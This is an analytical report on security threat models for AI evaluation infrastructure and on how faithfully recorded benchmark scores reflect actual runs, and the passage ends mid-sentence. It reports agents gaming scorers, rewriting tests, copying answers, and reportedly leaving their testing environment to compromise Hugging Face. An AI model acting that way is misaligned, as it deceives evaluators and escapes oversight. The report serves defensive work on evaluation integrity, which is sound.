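# Security threat models for AI evaluation infrastructure and the reproducibility of recorded results

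## What an evaluation run consists of and what its recorded result claims

An AI evaluation tests an AI system by giving it an input and applying a scoring rule to its output. Testers usually use a benchmark, a fixed collection of such tests with a rule for marking them, and publish a single number, such as "Model M solved 70% of benchmark B". That number comes from an evaluation run, which is one execution of a model or an agent on a set of scenarios, ending in scores. An agent is a model plus software that lets it act, for instance by running commands or browsing the web. A run can differ from its publisher's description for reasons unrelated to how capable the model is.

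People who had no part in an evaluation run act on its score. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) points out that benchmark scores shape decisions about release, funding and deployment. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a notice from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists business decision-makers, procurement specialists and technical integrators among the users of evaluation reports. Regulators are a growing part of the audience, and PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* describes an increasing official emphasis on independent testing before deployment. Most of these readers never watch a run and receive only the score and perhaps a page on method.

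### One scenario, from loading to log

For example, each scenario in the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified starts from an issue (a report filed on GitHub about a popular Python project). The system under test has to change the project's code to resolve the issue.

A run starts with the harness, the software that sends scenarios to the model, runs the model's actions, calls the scorer and writes the log. One example is Inspect, which the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) publishes. The harness reads a scenario from the scenario set, a fixed version of the tasks or prompts that the run is supposed to cover. In Inspect, according to UK AISI's *inspect_ai.log*, a scenario has an identifier, an input and a target answer, and may also have files and a setup script. The harness uses these to prepare the environment: the containers (sealed-off software packages that behave like small separate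 computers), software versions, computing resources and network access. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) calls for a wiped and freshly seeded environment before every attempt, because whatever one attempt leaves behind can contaminate the next.

Inside the environment, the model works through a scaffold, a program that gives it tools, memory and a loop of actions. The scaffold sends the model the text of the issue and a list of tools. The model outputs a request, for example to open a file. The software carries out the request in the container, and the contents of the file become part of the model's next input. This loop can repeat a few times or thousands of times, until the model submits its work or the run reaches a cap on steps, time or cost. The configuration includes these caps, the prompts, the tools, the number of attempts and the sampling settings, which control how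 much randomness goes into the model's choice of words. Kirgis and colleagues note that the benchmark, the scaffold and the model provider each supply part of the agent's input, so reconstructing the exact input afterwards can be hard.

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses "agent harness" for the scaffold and "evaluation harness" for what this report calls the harness. In other writing, "harness" alone can mean either.

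When the loop ends, the scorer turns the output into a score. For SWE-bench Verified, the scorer is the project's own test suite, and an attempt passes only if the failing tests now succeed and nothing that worked before has broken. Other benchmarks compare the answer with a stored string or have a second language model grade it using a marking guide. What the scorer checks matters a good deal. In an example from Anthropic, an agent finishes by saying it has booked a flight, and the proper test is whether the reservation exists in the database.

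Then the harness writes the log. Its core is the transcript, the full sequence of inputs, outputs and tool calls for one scenario. The transcript is part of the run record, which is everything stored about the run: configuration, versions, transcripts, scores, errors and times. An Inspect log has fields for the model, scenario identifiers, limits, scorers, installed package versions and the exact revision of the evaluation code. Another field shows whether the working copy contained uncommitted changes. The log also records any switch to a fallback model during a scenario. Some of the record depends on settings. By default, as UK AISI's *Log Files* explains, Inspect keeps the raw requests and responses only for the first few calls to each model and for calls that fail. Inspect also writes logs for crashed and interrupted runs, so *Log Files* tells users to check a log's status before they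 analyse its results.

The last step combines the scores, and the same transcripts can give very different results depending on how the tester combines them. Suppose an agent solves every scenario with probability 0.75 on each attempt, independently, and the tester allows three attempts. The average over attempts is 75%. If the tester counts a scenario as solved when at least one attempt succeeds (pass@3), the result is 1 − 0.25³, or about 98%. If all three attempts have to succeed (pass^3), it is 0.75³, or about 42%.

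### The full claim behind "70%"

Written out, "Model M solved 70% of benchmark B" comes to something like this:

> Between these dates, the model that provider P serves under the name M made k attempts at each scenario in version v of benchmark B, in environment E, using version s of scaffold S with these prompts, tools, sampling settings and limits. Version g of scorer G judged every attempt. The publisher treated crashes, refusals and timeouts in this way, combined the scores by this rule, and obtained 70%.

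Each clause can be false while the others are true. The short sentence also has a misleading subject, because M did not solve anything alone. Anthropic says explicitly that an evaluation of an agent tests the scaffold and the model together. The scaffold's effect can be large. Kirgis and colleagues cite work in which adding missing tools often raised performance by more than 10%.

*EvoX* (2026) builds this into its notation. It describes an execution by its task τᵢ, model mₖ and agent harness aⱼ (a scaffold, in the terms above), together with conditions φᵢₖ that the experimenter controls from outside and behaviour νᵢⱼₖ that is native to the scaffold. The native term carries all three subscripts because the scaffold's contribution may differ for every pairing of task and model, so a tester cannot measure it once and subtract it everywhere. To address this, the paper has the experimenter declare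 in advance which conditions are locked, which are shared and which each scaffold may handle in its own way.

*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) assigns individual decisions to either the scaffold or the model, including whether to retry a failed call, when to fetch the next page of results, how to remove duplicates and when to submit. Where the scaffold makes decisions that readers would credit to the model, the paper reclassifies the score as the performance of a model–scaffold system. Where the scorer checks only the shape of a submission, the paper calls the result "self-report compliance", which is much less than most leaderboard readers take a score to mean.

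The name M is also less precise than it looks. *Best Practice*, a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (nine countries and the European Union), warns that providers may serve the same underlying model with materially different capabilities. For example, one provider may set a shorter limit on input length or store the model's internal numbers at lower precision.

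Public result tables include only a fraction of this information. In the road map for its new testing programme, AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), NIST (2026) says it will show the dataset, task, model name, metric, scores and uncertainty for each result. That is a respectable list for a leaderboard, and many publishers omit the uncertainty. The remaining clauses must still be recorded somewhere for anyone to check them.

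### Correspondence, reproducibility and validity

People who doubt a published score often conflate three separate questions: whether the run happened as stated, whether repeating it would give the same number, and whether the number measures the ability that people take it to measure. The first question is about correspondence, which means that what the testers executed matches what the result describes. The second is about reproducibility, and the third is about validity.

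A result can have any of these properties and lack the others. An honest, fully documented run may not repeat exactly, because a model can produce different outputs from the same input. According to the International Network's guide, some variation remains even when testers set sampling randomness to zero. A failed repetition alone is therefore weak evidence of misreporting.

The reverse case, in which a wrong result is reproducible, is more awkward. If a provider quietly answers every request for M with a cheaper model, repeated runs will produce much the same score, but for the wrong model. An accidental error can have the same effect. Kirgis and colleagues list a bug in the scoring of HCAST, a set of software tasks, that led to a 16% underestimate for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anyone who re-ran the tasks with the same faulty code would presumably have found the same shortfall and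 taken it for confirmation.

Even a run that matches its description and repeats well can mislead readers about an agent's ability. Some coding agents have found the correct fix in the project's own version history and copied it. Every clause of the long claim above may hold for such a run, with the stated tests passing in the stated environment, yet the score is little evidence of whether the agent can repair software. A milder version of this problem occurs when the agent solves the task legitimately. Kirgis and colleagues cite a finding that project maintainers would reject half of the SWE-bench solutions that pass the tests.

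Validity has by far the largest literature, and its vocabulary partly obscures correspondence, which is whether the run happened as stated. Kirgis and colleagues use "internal validity" to mean that scores track capability, and they include under it both agents that take shortcuts and agents that rewrite the evaluation code to report success. They use "external validity" to mean that the capability carries over to real use. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, as the International Network summarises it, requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility, but does not list correspondence separately. A strict reading of internal validity would catch some failures of correspondence, such as a broken scorer, but an evaluator could work through the whole list in good faith without asking whether the model behind the interface was the one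 named. The other questions depend on correspondence, because if the run did not happen as stated, an argument about what its score measures applies to a different run.

### Why secret test data does not make a result trustworthy

OpenSSF's *CIA Triad*, a glossary entry that draws on NIST, defines the three properties that information security conventionally protects. Confidentiality means preserving restrictions on who may see information. Integrity means guarding against improper modification or destruction, and includes authenticity (the information comes from its supposed source) and non-repudiation (the source cannot later deny providing it). Availability means timely and reliable access. In an evaluation, confidentiality mostly concerns the test questions and the model's weights, and integrity concerns every step from scenario to published number. Availability concerns whether people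 can still access the logs, the environment and the model when they want to check the result.

Most of the public effort goes into keeping questions secret. In AITE, for example, outside parties submit datasets that no model developer can see, and NIST runs the models on them in a closed environment. NIST promises in its *FAQs* to protect the submitted data and models as controlled unclassified information, a US government category for sensitive material that is not classified. This secrecy serves the worthwhile aim of protecting validity by preventing contamination, in which a model has seen the test questions during training and scores higher than its ability warrants.

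Keeping the questions secret does not ensure that the recorded result is correct. Suppose nobody outside the closed environment has seen a question and a model scores 62%, but a staff member changes the figure to 70% before it goes on the website. This breaches the integrity of the result without breaching the confidentiality of the questions, which the staff member never needed to read. A harness that sends its requests to the wrong model, or skips fifty scenarios after a crash, does similar damage without anyone being dishonest.

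Changing a score is also an ordinary operation. A tester who finds a bug in the judging model, for instance, can correct a single score with an Inspect function that keeps the old value, records the editor's name and reason, and recalculates the totals. But the log is a file, and UK AISI documents how to load it, alter it and write it back, so someone who controls the file can change a score without leaving a correction history.

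Keeping a benchmark secret removes one source of false scores, because an agent with web access cannot look up answers that nobody has posted. Kirgis and colleagues report some browsing agents finding benchmark datasets online during a test. But outsiders cannot repeat a test whose questions they may not see, so they depend more on the operator's word. When the benchmark and transcripts are public, nothing remains confidential, but any reader can rerun the scorer and compare the results.

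### What a hash and a digital signature do

A cryptographic hash function lets readers check whether a file has changed by computing a short string of fixed length, called a digest, from a file of any size. NIST requires that nobody can feasibly construct an input that yields a digest chosen in advance, or find two different inputs that yield the same digest. According to NIST, changing a single bit of the file produces a completely different digest. A tester can therefore publish the digest of a log today, and a reader who obtains the log next year can recompute the digest to see whether the file is the same. The operator of a hidden test can also publish the digest of its question file before the run and later show an auditor that the questions have not changed, without releasing them to the public.

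A digest does not identify who created it, so an attacker who can replace both a log and its digest can make the two match. A digital signature addresses this with two linked keys, a private one that only the signer holds and a public one that anyone may have. The signer uses the private key to compute a signature, normally over the digest rather than the whole file, as IEEE's *Cryptographic Hash Function* describes, and anyone with the public key can check it. A successful check establishes that the holder of the private key signed the content and that it has not been altered since.

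A signature on a log does not establish that the log's content is true. The employee who turned 62% into 70% could sign the altered log, or pass it to a colleague who signs it unread, and every later check of the signature would succeed. The signature would still be useful because it ties the organisation to that version of the log and makes that version hard to disown later.

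## A threat model for recorded results

A signed log can still be false, so anyone relying on a published score has to ask who could have made it false. Security engineers approach such questions with a threat model, a description of what needs protection, who could damage it, what each of them can reach, and what the defender will trust without checking. For a recorded result, what needs protection is the correspondence between the record and what happened during the evaluation.

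### The result as a formula

A recorded result has this form:

> R = A( g( run(M, C, E, s) ) for every s in S )

M is the model, C is the configuration (including the scaffold), E is the environment, S is the scenario set and s is a single scenario in S. In the long claim above, S and s referred to the scaffold instead. The expression run(M, C, E, s) stands for everything the attempt at s produces, including the changes it leaves in the environment. The scorer g turns this into a score, the aggregation A combines all the scores, and R is the figure the publisher records. Correspondence holds when every recorded term is the one the testers executed and R follows from those terms.

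A hypothetical developer announces that its model M solved 350 of 500 coding tasks, or 70.0%. M had one attempt at each task. The scorer gave each task 1 if all its tests passed and 0 otherwise. The aggregation step divided the sum of these scores by 500, so each task is worth 0.2 percentage points.

Suppose M solved 330 of the 500 tasks (66.0%), but someone typed 70.0% into the results table. R then doesn't follow from the terms, and anyone who has the 500 individual scores can discover this by adding them up. Now suppose the company serving M sent 100 of the tasks to a stronger model, which solved 90 of them, while M solved 260 of the other 400. The scores add up to 350, which matches the recorded 70.0%, so checking the arithmetic reveals no error. But M attempted only 400 of the 500 tasks that the record says it attempted, and it solved 65% of those 400.

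Correspondence also requires more than a correct total. If faulty tests pass ten wrong solutions and fail ten right ones, the total is still 350, but the record is false for twenty tasks and would mislead a researcher who wanted to know which kinds of task M can solve.

M does not have to score 70.0% every time. Its outputs vary, so it might solve 344 tasks on Monday and 357 on Tuesday, and both records can be true. But a record that presents the best of five runs as the only run would be false. Choosing the best run is part of the aggregation, so leaving it out misstates A even though every individual score is genuine.

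### Who can change which term

The developer of M, or whoever submits it to a leaderboard (a public ranking of models by score), has the most obvious motive, since a high score attracts customers and funding. *TRUST* (2026), a proposed framework for decentralised AI services, lists selective submission as a threat to leaderboards. A company doing this tests several versions privately and submits only those that score well. The paper also lists cherry-picking, in which someone keeps only the favourable comparisons from finished results. A developer can also gain from a low score if a high score on a dangerous skill would oblige it to add safeguards or delay a release.

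How much a developer can change depends on who runs the test. When an outside evaluator runs it, the developer still decides which model runs under the name M and may recommend settings. When the developer runs it, the developer can change every term. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, a report from the think tank IAPS, point out that senior leaders often have authority to override security controls, can present unusual access as a business need, and may influence internal reviews. They are worried about executives who secretly alter a model, but the same powers would help someone alter a test result. One of their precedents, the Volkswagen emissions fraud, was a case of cheating on a test.

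The company serving the model may be the developer or a separate host that sells access to it. It receives each request and returns an output, and the evaluator normally cannot see what happens in between. The obvious motive for changing the model is to cut costs, because a smaller model or lower numerical precision uses less computing power. A host that recognised benchmark requests could also send them to a better model than its customers get. Either way, the company can change M, and the parts of C that it controls, without access to the evaluator's computers. It usually cannot affect the scorer, unless the scorer is a language model that the same company serves.

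The evaluator's own staff already have the access an intruder would have to steal, and they may misuse it to meet a deadline, settle a grudge or keep a client happy. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams et al., 2025) warns that reviewers who want to retain a large client may be too generous, and that selling the client other services, such as model evaluations, can create a conflict of interest. An evaluation firm paid by the developers it tests is in much the same position. An insider also doesn't need much skill. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) studies remote tests in which outsiders can examine some of a model's internal workings. It grades attackers by operational capacity, from OC1 (hobbyists) to OC5 (state programmes with very large resources), and places sabotage by a rogue contractor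 at OC1.

Outside intruders span more of that scale. At OC2, attackers trick evaluators into revealing their passwords. At OC5, a government programme infiltrates the evaluator's systems to steal the model's weights or manipulate the evaluation. Once inside, an intruder can change whatever the stolen account can change. Banerjee and Aarne leave financially motivated criminals off their list of main attackers because tampering with a model is technically demanding and pays badly compared with theft or ransomware. This argument is weaker for recorded results, since changing a number in a database takes far less skill than poisoning a model's training data. It is less clear whether anybody would pay a criminal to do it.

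Suppliers provide the tasks, answer labels, containers and software that the evaluator did not make. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) notes that benchmarks generally come from third parties, and that trust can break at any link between the benchmark maker, the dataset curator and the model developer. Its example is FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark with hidden questions from the research organisation Epoch AI. After OpenAI announced its FrontierMath results, Epoch AI disclosed that OpenAI had funded the benchmark's creation. Epoch AI later updated the questions after an internal review found errors in some. Neither fact shows that anyone falsified a score, but a reader could not have learned either from the score alone. A supplier's mistake can also affect far more results than a dishonest employee can, because it affects everyone who uses the product.

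The tested system belongs on the list even though it has no motive in the human sense, because training can favour whatever scores well, including methods the testers did not intend. An agent also needs real access to do its work. Zheng, Di and colleagues (2026), in *BenchShield*, a system for monitoring agent evaluations, assume that the agent may run arbitrary commands, edit files, call tools and adapt to feedback. The scorer has to read what the agent submits, so g is less separate from the run than it looks in the formula. In one of the *BenchShield* cases, an agent submitted a mathematical proof whose source code switched off a check that the scorer relied on. NIST sorts the cheating it has found into solution contamination, in which a model obtains information that improperly reveals the answer, and grader gaming, in which the model exploits a gap in the automated scoring. An agent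 may also reach beyond the test. PYMNTS mentions reports that OpenAI models left their testing environment and compromised Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and datasets.

An honest error requires no motive or special access. A tester mistypes a model name or forgets to update a package, and the run goes ahead. For each actor and term, the table gives an example of what the actor can do to the term, or the condition under which the actor can reach it.

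| Actor | Model M | Configuration C | Environment E | Scenario set S | Scorer g | Aggregation A and figure R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer or submitter | Submits a special version | Recommends flattering settings | Only if it runs the test | Only if it runs the test | Only if it runs the test | Publishes only the best run |
| Company serving the model | Answers with another model | Shortens inputs or lowers precision | No direct reach | No direct reach | Only if it serves the judging model | No direct reach |
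| Evaluator's staff | Send requests to the wrong model | Change prompts or limits | Change containers or resources | Leave out tasks | Change tests or the marking guide | Change scores or totals |
| Outside intruder | With access to the serving company | With access to the evaluator | With access to the evaluator | With access to the evaluator | With access to the evaluator | With access to the evaluator |
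| Supplier of software or labels | Ships a harness that calls the wrong model | Changes the harness's defaults | Ships an altered package | Ships altered tasks | Ships wrong labels or tests | Ships faulty totalling code |
| Tested system | Gets help from another model | Evades limits on time or tools | Changes files or uses the network | Crashes a task, which then drops out | Changes the tests or what they read | Writes to an exposed log |
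| Honest error | Mistyped model name | Outdated default | Wrong package version | Tasks lost in a crash | Bug in a test | Wrong denominator |

One organisation can occupy several rows. If the invented developer trained M, served it, ran the 500 tasks and published the 70.0%, then the developer, the serving company and the evaluator's staff all answer to the same management. Bringing in an outside evaluator removes the developer's control over E, S, g and A, but not over M, because the evaluator still sends its requests to the developer's servers.

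Most of the entries describe something crossing a trust boundary, a point where data or control passes from a less trusted component to a more trusted one. The model's output enters the harness, the agent's files enter the scorer, a supplier's package enters the container, and a figure from the log enters a web page. These boundaries are the natural places for checks, but a check offers little protection against someone who controls both sides.

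### Why honest error belongs in a security model

Security models usually describe opponents, but this one also includes error because a reader of the record often cannot tell an error from an attack. Suppose again that M solved 330 tasks and the log shows 350. An employee may have changed twenty zeros to ones, the agent may have fooled twenty sets of tests, a supplier's update may have made some tests too lenient, or a tester may have loaded last year's version of the scorer by mistake. In each case the log contains 350 ones, and anyone who relies on it makes the same wrong decision.

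Many of the same controls work whether a change was accidental or deliberate. Comparing the task identifiers in the log with the published list exposes missing tasks, whether a crash or an employee removed them. Comparing the scorer's digest with the expected one reveals a changed scorer, whatever the reason for the change. Reviewers can therefore report that the record doesn't match the run without accusing anybody of fraud, which is much harder to prove.

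Tlaie and Farrell grade each threat by the attacker's capacity and by intentionality, which is how far the threat depends on someone wanting it to happen. Intentionality runs from I1 to I5. Accidentally posting an access key in public is I1, an evaluator carelessly storing passwords in an unsecured place is I2, and state espionage is I5. An accident can also enable an attack, because anyone who finds the posted key may be able to tamper with the evaluation.

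Unlike a mistake, an attacker can adapt to the checks in place. For example, an employee who can write to both a log and its digest can replace the two together so that they still match. A control that works against a determined attacker will often catch mistakes too, but testers can't assume that a control that catches mistakes will stop an attacker.

### What existing frameworks protect

Banerjee and Aarne give the fullest treatment of integrity for AI systems. They define it as freedom from secret or unauthorised modifications that could compromise a system's outputs or behaviour. They divide attacks into sabotage, which makes a model less capable, and subversion, which makes it serve the attacker. Their main actors are nation states, insiders, misaligned AI agents (systems that have developed goals their developers did not intend) and terrorist organisations. All four pursue goals, and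 the list does not include people who make honest errors. The definition would also fail to cover many such errors, because a tester who has permission to install packages and openly installs the wrong version of one has done nothing secret or unauthorised.

Their defences fall under four headings:

- **Infrastructure security** protects the weights, the training data and the filters that screen that data.
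- **Data auditing** looks for poisoned training data and records where the data came from.
- **Model auditing** examines a finished model's behaviour and internal workings for signs of tampering.
- **AI control** monitors and restricts a deployed model on the assumption that it may be compromised.

Several of these measures would help with an evaluation. To guard against model swap attacks, in which an adversary replaces legitimate weights with a poisoned version, Banerjee and Aarne recommend regularly comparing the digest of the served weights with a reference digest. They also want providers to be able to prove to users which model version and system prompt (the provider's standing instructions to the model) they are dealing with. Such proof would protect M and part of C in the formula.

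The other terms get much less attention. Evaluation results appear as metadata in signed records of model checkpoints (saved versions of a model), next to the training data sources and training settings. A signature on such a record would not show that anyone had run the 500 tasks. Banerjee and Aarne consider sabotage relatively easy to detect because it would lower scores on capability benchmarks. But if a saboteur lowers M's true result from 70.0% to 60.0%, and a faulty scorer or a dishonest employee still produces 350 passes, the recorded result stays at 70.0% and the sabotage goes undetected. This defence therefore depends on evaluation records, which the framework leaves largely unprotected.

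Homewood and colleagues approach the subject from corporate governance, proposing reviews in which an independent party checks whether an AI company follows its own safety framework, the document that commits it to managing severe risks. They distinguish compliance from adequacy, meaning whether the framework is good enough. They sort the reviewer's evidence into four tiers (structural, procedural, operational and technical). Evaluation results are in the technical tier, which they recommend using only in the most comprehensive type of review. The simplest type relies on structural sources such as organisation charts and board minutes.

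Even a comprehensive review can treat an evaluation result as evidence without checking it. Suppose a safety framework requires extra safeguards once a model solves 75% of the 500 tasks. The reviewer sees a recorded result of 70.0% and no extra safeguards, and finds the company compliant. If M had actually solved 380 tasks, or 76.0%, the finding would be wrong, even though the reviewer had read every document correctly. Homewood and colleagues list system logs and the reviewer's own tests as possible sources, so a diligent reviewer could investigate, but they give no procedure for matching a recorded result to the run that produced it.

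More technical work tends to concentrate on a few actors or terms. Zheng and colleagues treat integrity as a property of the whole path from what an agent can see or change to its final score, but their only adversary is the agent together with any untrusted code it runs. They trust the computer that hosts the evaluation, so their model excludes an employee who edits scores on it. *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* (2026) tracks leaks of test material through training, through retrieval during the test, and through the prompts, scaffold or scorer inputs. All three concern exposure to tasks or answers, which is closer to validity than to correspondence. *RewardHackingAgents* (2026) separates the integrity of the evaluation code from the integrity of access to test data, and leaves the provenance of the reported numbers to future work.

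Tlaie and Farrell come closest to covering the whole formula. They propose checking a model's digest or signature before the test, so that nobody can substitute a simpler or cleaned-up model, and anchoring the results in a tamper-evident log, so that nobody can alter them unnoticed afterwards. The log would also preserve evidence about the steps in between, including any scoring bug, but someone would still have to look for the bug.

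### How much protection a result needs

Many people who build benchmarks would consider a threat model like this excessive. A graduate student comparing two prompts on 500 public tasks is an unlikely target for a foreign intelligence service, and access controls take time away from research. Even Banerjee and Aarne, who want more protection, concede that many of their measures impose "significant productivity taxes" that discourage companies from adopting them. Homewood and colleagues note that narrowing a review's scope doesn't reduce some of its costs, which may make reviews impractical for smaller AI companies.

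Outside checking is expensive as well. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, define four AI Assurance Levels for audits of leading AI companies. They estimate, with very high uncertainty, that an audit costs $300,000 to $600,000 at the lowest level, $1 million or more at the second, and several million dollars a year at the top two. These audits cover far more than one benchmark score, but their cost is why nobody proposes one for every leaderboard entry.

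Proposals usually call for more protection when the decision at stake is more important. Banerjee and Aarne scale their proposed standards to the attacker. The first level should withstand criminal groups and insiders with about ten experienced people and up to $1 million. The second is for operations with around 100 people, a year and up to $10 million, and the third is for states that can commit 1,000 people over several years and close to $1 billion. Brundage and colleagues define their levels by how much deception an audit can rule out. At the lowest level, auditors largely take the company's word and would miss intentional concealment. At the second, they repeat a sample of the company's evaluations, which can expose carelessness and cherry-picking but not sophisticated fraud. The highest level is for cases where the auditor must assume that the company will exploit every opportunity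 to cheat. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues judged the top two levels not yet feasible.

On this view, the precautions that a score of 70.0% needs depend on how it is used. For a paper about prompting, it is probably enough to keep the versions, settings, transcripts and individual scores, and to publish as much of this as possible. NIST suggests that evaluators who can't share transcripts may still help build confidence by disclosing the configuration and how they reviewed the transcripts. A government department about to spend millions on M has reason to ask someone other than the seller to repeat some of the tasks. If the score determines whether a company may release a model that could help with cyberattacks, no single organisation should control every term.

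The objection also doesn't address two rows of the table. Even if nobody sets out to attack a small academic benchmark, it still has bugs, and the agents it tests may find shortcuts.

Proportionality is hard to apply because testers often don't know the stakes when they run a test. A score from a student project may end up in a procurement document two years later. By then, the provider may have withdrawn the model and the student may have deleted the containers. Nobody can then recover transcripts that the student didn't save. Saving them at the time takes little effort, while independent checks take much more work and can often wait until somebody wants to rely on the score. It therefore makes sense to keep a full record even of low-stakes runs, and to reserve independent checks for results that turn out to matter.

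## Was it the stated model with the stated settings?

Even with a complete log, readers must largely trust the provider about M and C, the model and the configuration. Most testers reach a model through an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another over a network. The log records the model name and settings the harness requested and the text it received. It usually contains no independent evidence of which weights produced the text or whether the provider applied the settings.

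### What a model name refers to

Providers sometimes update a model without changing its name. Willison (2025), a software developer who blogs about AI, noted one such update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. Dated names are safer because they distinguish versions. For example, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, the listing policy of a public leaderboard, gives gpt-4o-0513 and gpt-4o-0806 as an older and a newer model in one series. A run record that lists only "GPT-4o" could refer to either, and a run that continues through an update may contain answers from both versions.

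Providers also serve the same release differently, and many use fewer bits per weight to save memory (quantisation). *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) surveyed companies serving two open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download). Of the 36 services it classified, eight used 4-bit weights, six appeared to ignore the requested temperature (the main setting for randomness), and two added a system prompt of their own, with some services in more than one group. The providers' metadata and documentation disclosed the weight formats and system prompts, but a tester who didn't check them would record settings that never applied.

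A provider may also send only some requests to another model. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* that a provider may do this when one model is overloaded, so it need not be fraud. Suppose M would solve 70% of the tasks and the substitute would solve 50%. If the substitute answers 10% of the tasks, the expected score is 68%, and most readers would attribute the two-point drop to chance.

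That calculation assumes one request per task. An agent may send 50 requests on a single task, and if each has an independent 10% chance of going to the substitute, the chance that M handles all 50 is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. Nearly every task would then include output from both models, so sorting the finished tasks could not recover a score for M.

### How much the provider changes a score

Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports running several open-weight models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice science questions, and varying only the company serving them. Every model's score differed between providers. The widest published gap was for GLM-4.6, which scored around 80% with the best providers and below 40% with the worst, according to The Decoder's reading of Epoch AI's chart in *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*. Changing the prompt and temperature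 for another model, gpt-oss, moved its score only between 74% and 80%, a difference Epoch AI did not consider statistically significant on so few questions.

The 40-point gap may partly reflect rate limits, which are unrelated to which model a provider was serving. Epoch AI retried each failed request up to three times and then marked the question wrong, which it says is not its practice for the results it normally publishes. Some providers therefore scored badly because they refused requests that came too quickly. Other faults did affect the configuration. Several providers cut answers off below the length they advertised, even when the request set a higher limit. When requests went through OpenRouter, an intermediary that passes them on to many providers, the setting for how long gpt-oss should reason did not reach Amazon's service correctly. The model therefore performed the same at all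 three levels, and a log of those runs would list three configurations although only one was used.

A tester can find some of these faults by reading transcripts, because a truncated answer tends to stop mid-sentence. An ignored setting is harder to see. Mei and colleagues looked for ignored temperatures by sending 20 prompts at temperature 0 and again at temperature 1, then comparing the opening words. This check takes a few minutes and would be sensible before any long run.

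### How much the scaffold and harness change it

Epoch AI found that changing the scaffold alone moved the SWE-bench Verified score by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. How the scaffold calls the model also matters. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, reports a difference of 23 percentage points on tau-bench, a test of customer-service agents, between its own API and the generic format that most providers support.

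An even larger difference appeared in September 2026 on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of turn-based puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two scores for the same model, 62.7% and 99.9%. The lower score comes from ARC Prize's Standard harness, which is the same for every developer's model and carries forward only the notes the model saves. The higher score comes from its Provider Adapter harness, which uses features OpenAI designed for its models to preserve private reasoning between requests and condense long conversations so that earlier work remains usable.

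The two headline runs also differed in reasoning effort, which was set to maximum for the 62.7% run and "high" for the 99.9% run. At matched effort levels, the scores were 62.7% and 98.6% at maximum, and 54.8% and 99.9% at high. With effort set to "none", Astra still scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter harness, so on these games the model's access to its earlier work mattered far more than the effort setting.

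OpenAI had already complained about the Standard harness. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 13.3% on the public games with that harness and 38.3% with both features turned on. The Standard harness discarded the model's reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once a conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. OpenAI benefits from the higher score, but its own products do run with these features on. ARC Prize kept the Standard harness for comparing developers and now publishes both scores with labels.

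News reports often left out which harness produced a score. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol's figure came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%. Both of Astra's scores are genuine, but "GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3" omits the harness, which changed the score by more than 35 points. ARC Prize also can't see the private reasoning that the Provider Adapter harness preserves, so its logs can't include everything the model was working from.

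### A special version for the leaderboard

LMArena, now called Arena, ranks models by asking visitors to compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. When Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, it advertised an LMArena rating of 1417. The announcement, quoted in Willison's *Llama 4*, attributed the rating to "an experimental chat version" of Llama 4 Maverick. According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), that version ranked second, while the downloadable version of Maverick later ranked 32nd.

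In a statement that Willison reproduces, LMArena called the experimental version "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and said that Meta should have made this clearer. LMArena released more than 2,000 of the head-to-head comparisons. According to The Decoder, the model's answers in them tended to be longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. LMArena also added the downloadable version to the leaderboard and promised to revise its rules.

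Whether Meta broke the existing rules is debatable. LMSYS (2024), the group then running the leaderboard, had published a policy the year before that limited listings to models third parties could use. But heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that nothing specifically prohibited customised versions and that the entry carried the name "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental". The leaderboard had therefore named the tested model correctly, but people were misled when they took that model's rating as evidence about the Maverick they could download.

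The rules now require a developer that wants a score for a model before its release to confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If Arena learns that they differ, it removes the entry until it can test the public version. The April 30 version of the policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), contained the same requirement but also allowed the provider to choose a system prompt. The current text no longer includes the sentence allowing this. The policy doesn't explain how Arena would discover a difference, so the written confirmation mainly makes a false claim more embarrassing. Arena's listings have also become more specific. In October 2026, its *Leaderboard Changelog* recorded additions such as "Kimi K3.1 Pro (Max)", which includes the effort level, and a Nemotron model marked "NVFP4", a 4-bit weight format.

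Developers may still test several private variants. *The Leaderboard Illusion* found that one developer had tested 27 before releasing a model that took second place. Ratings contain random error, so the top-rated of 27 equally good variants would on average score about two standard errors above its true rating. LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that this bias vanishes rapidly as new votes arrive. That is correct for a model that stays on the site under the same name, and Arena now marks such scores as preliminary until enough new votes have come in. Later votes don't help a reader who saw the score on launch day, however.

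### Testing a model's identity from its answers

For open-weight models, an outsider can run a trusted copy and compare its answers with the provider's. Cai and colleagues frame this as a statistical test. The null hypothesis, the assumption that stands until the evidence counts against it, is that the provider is honest:

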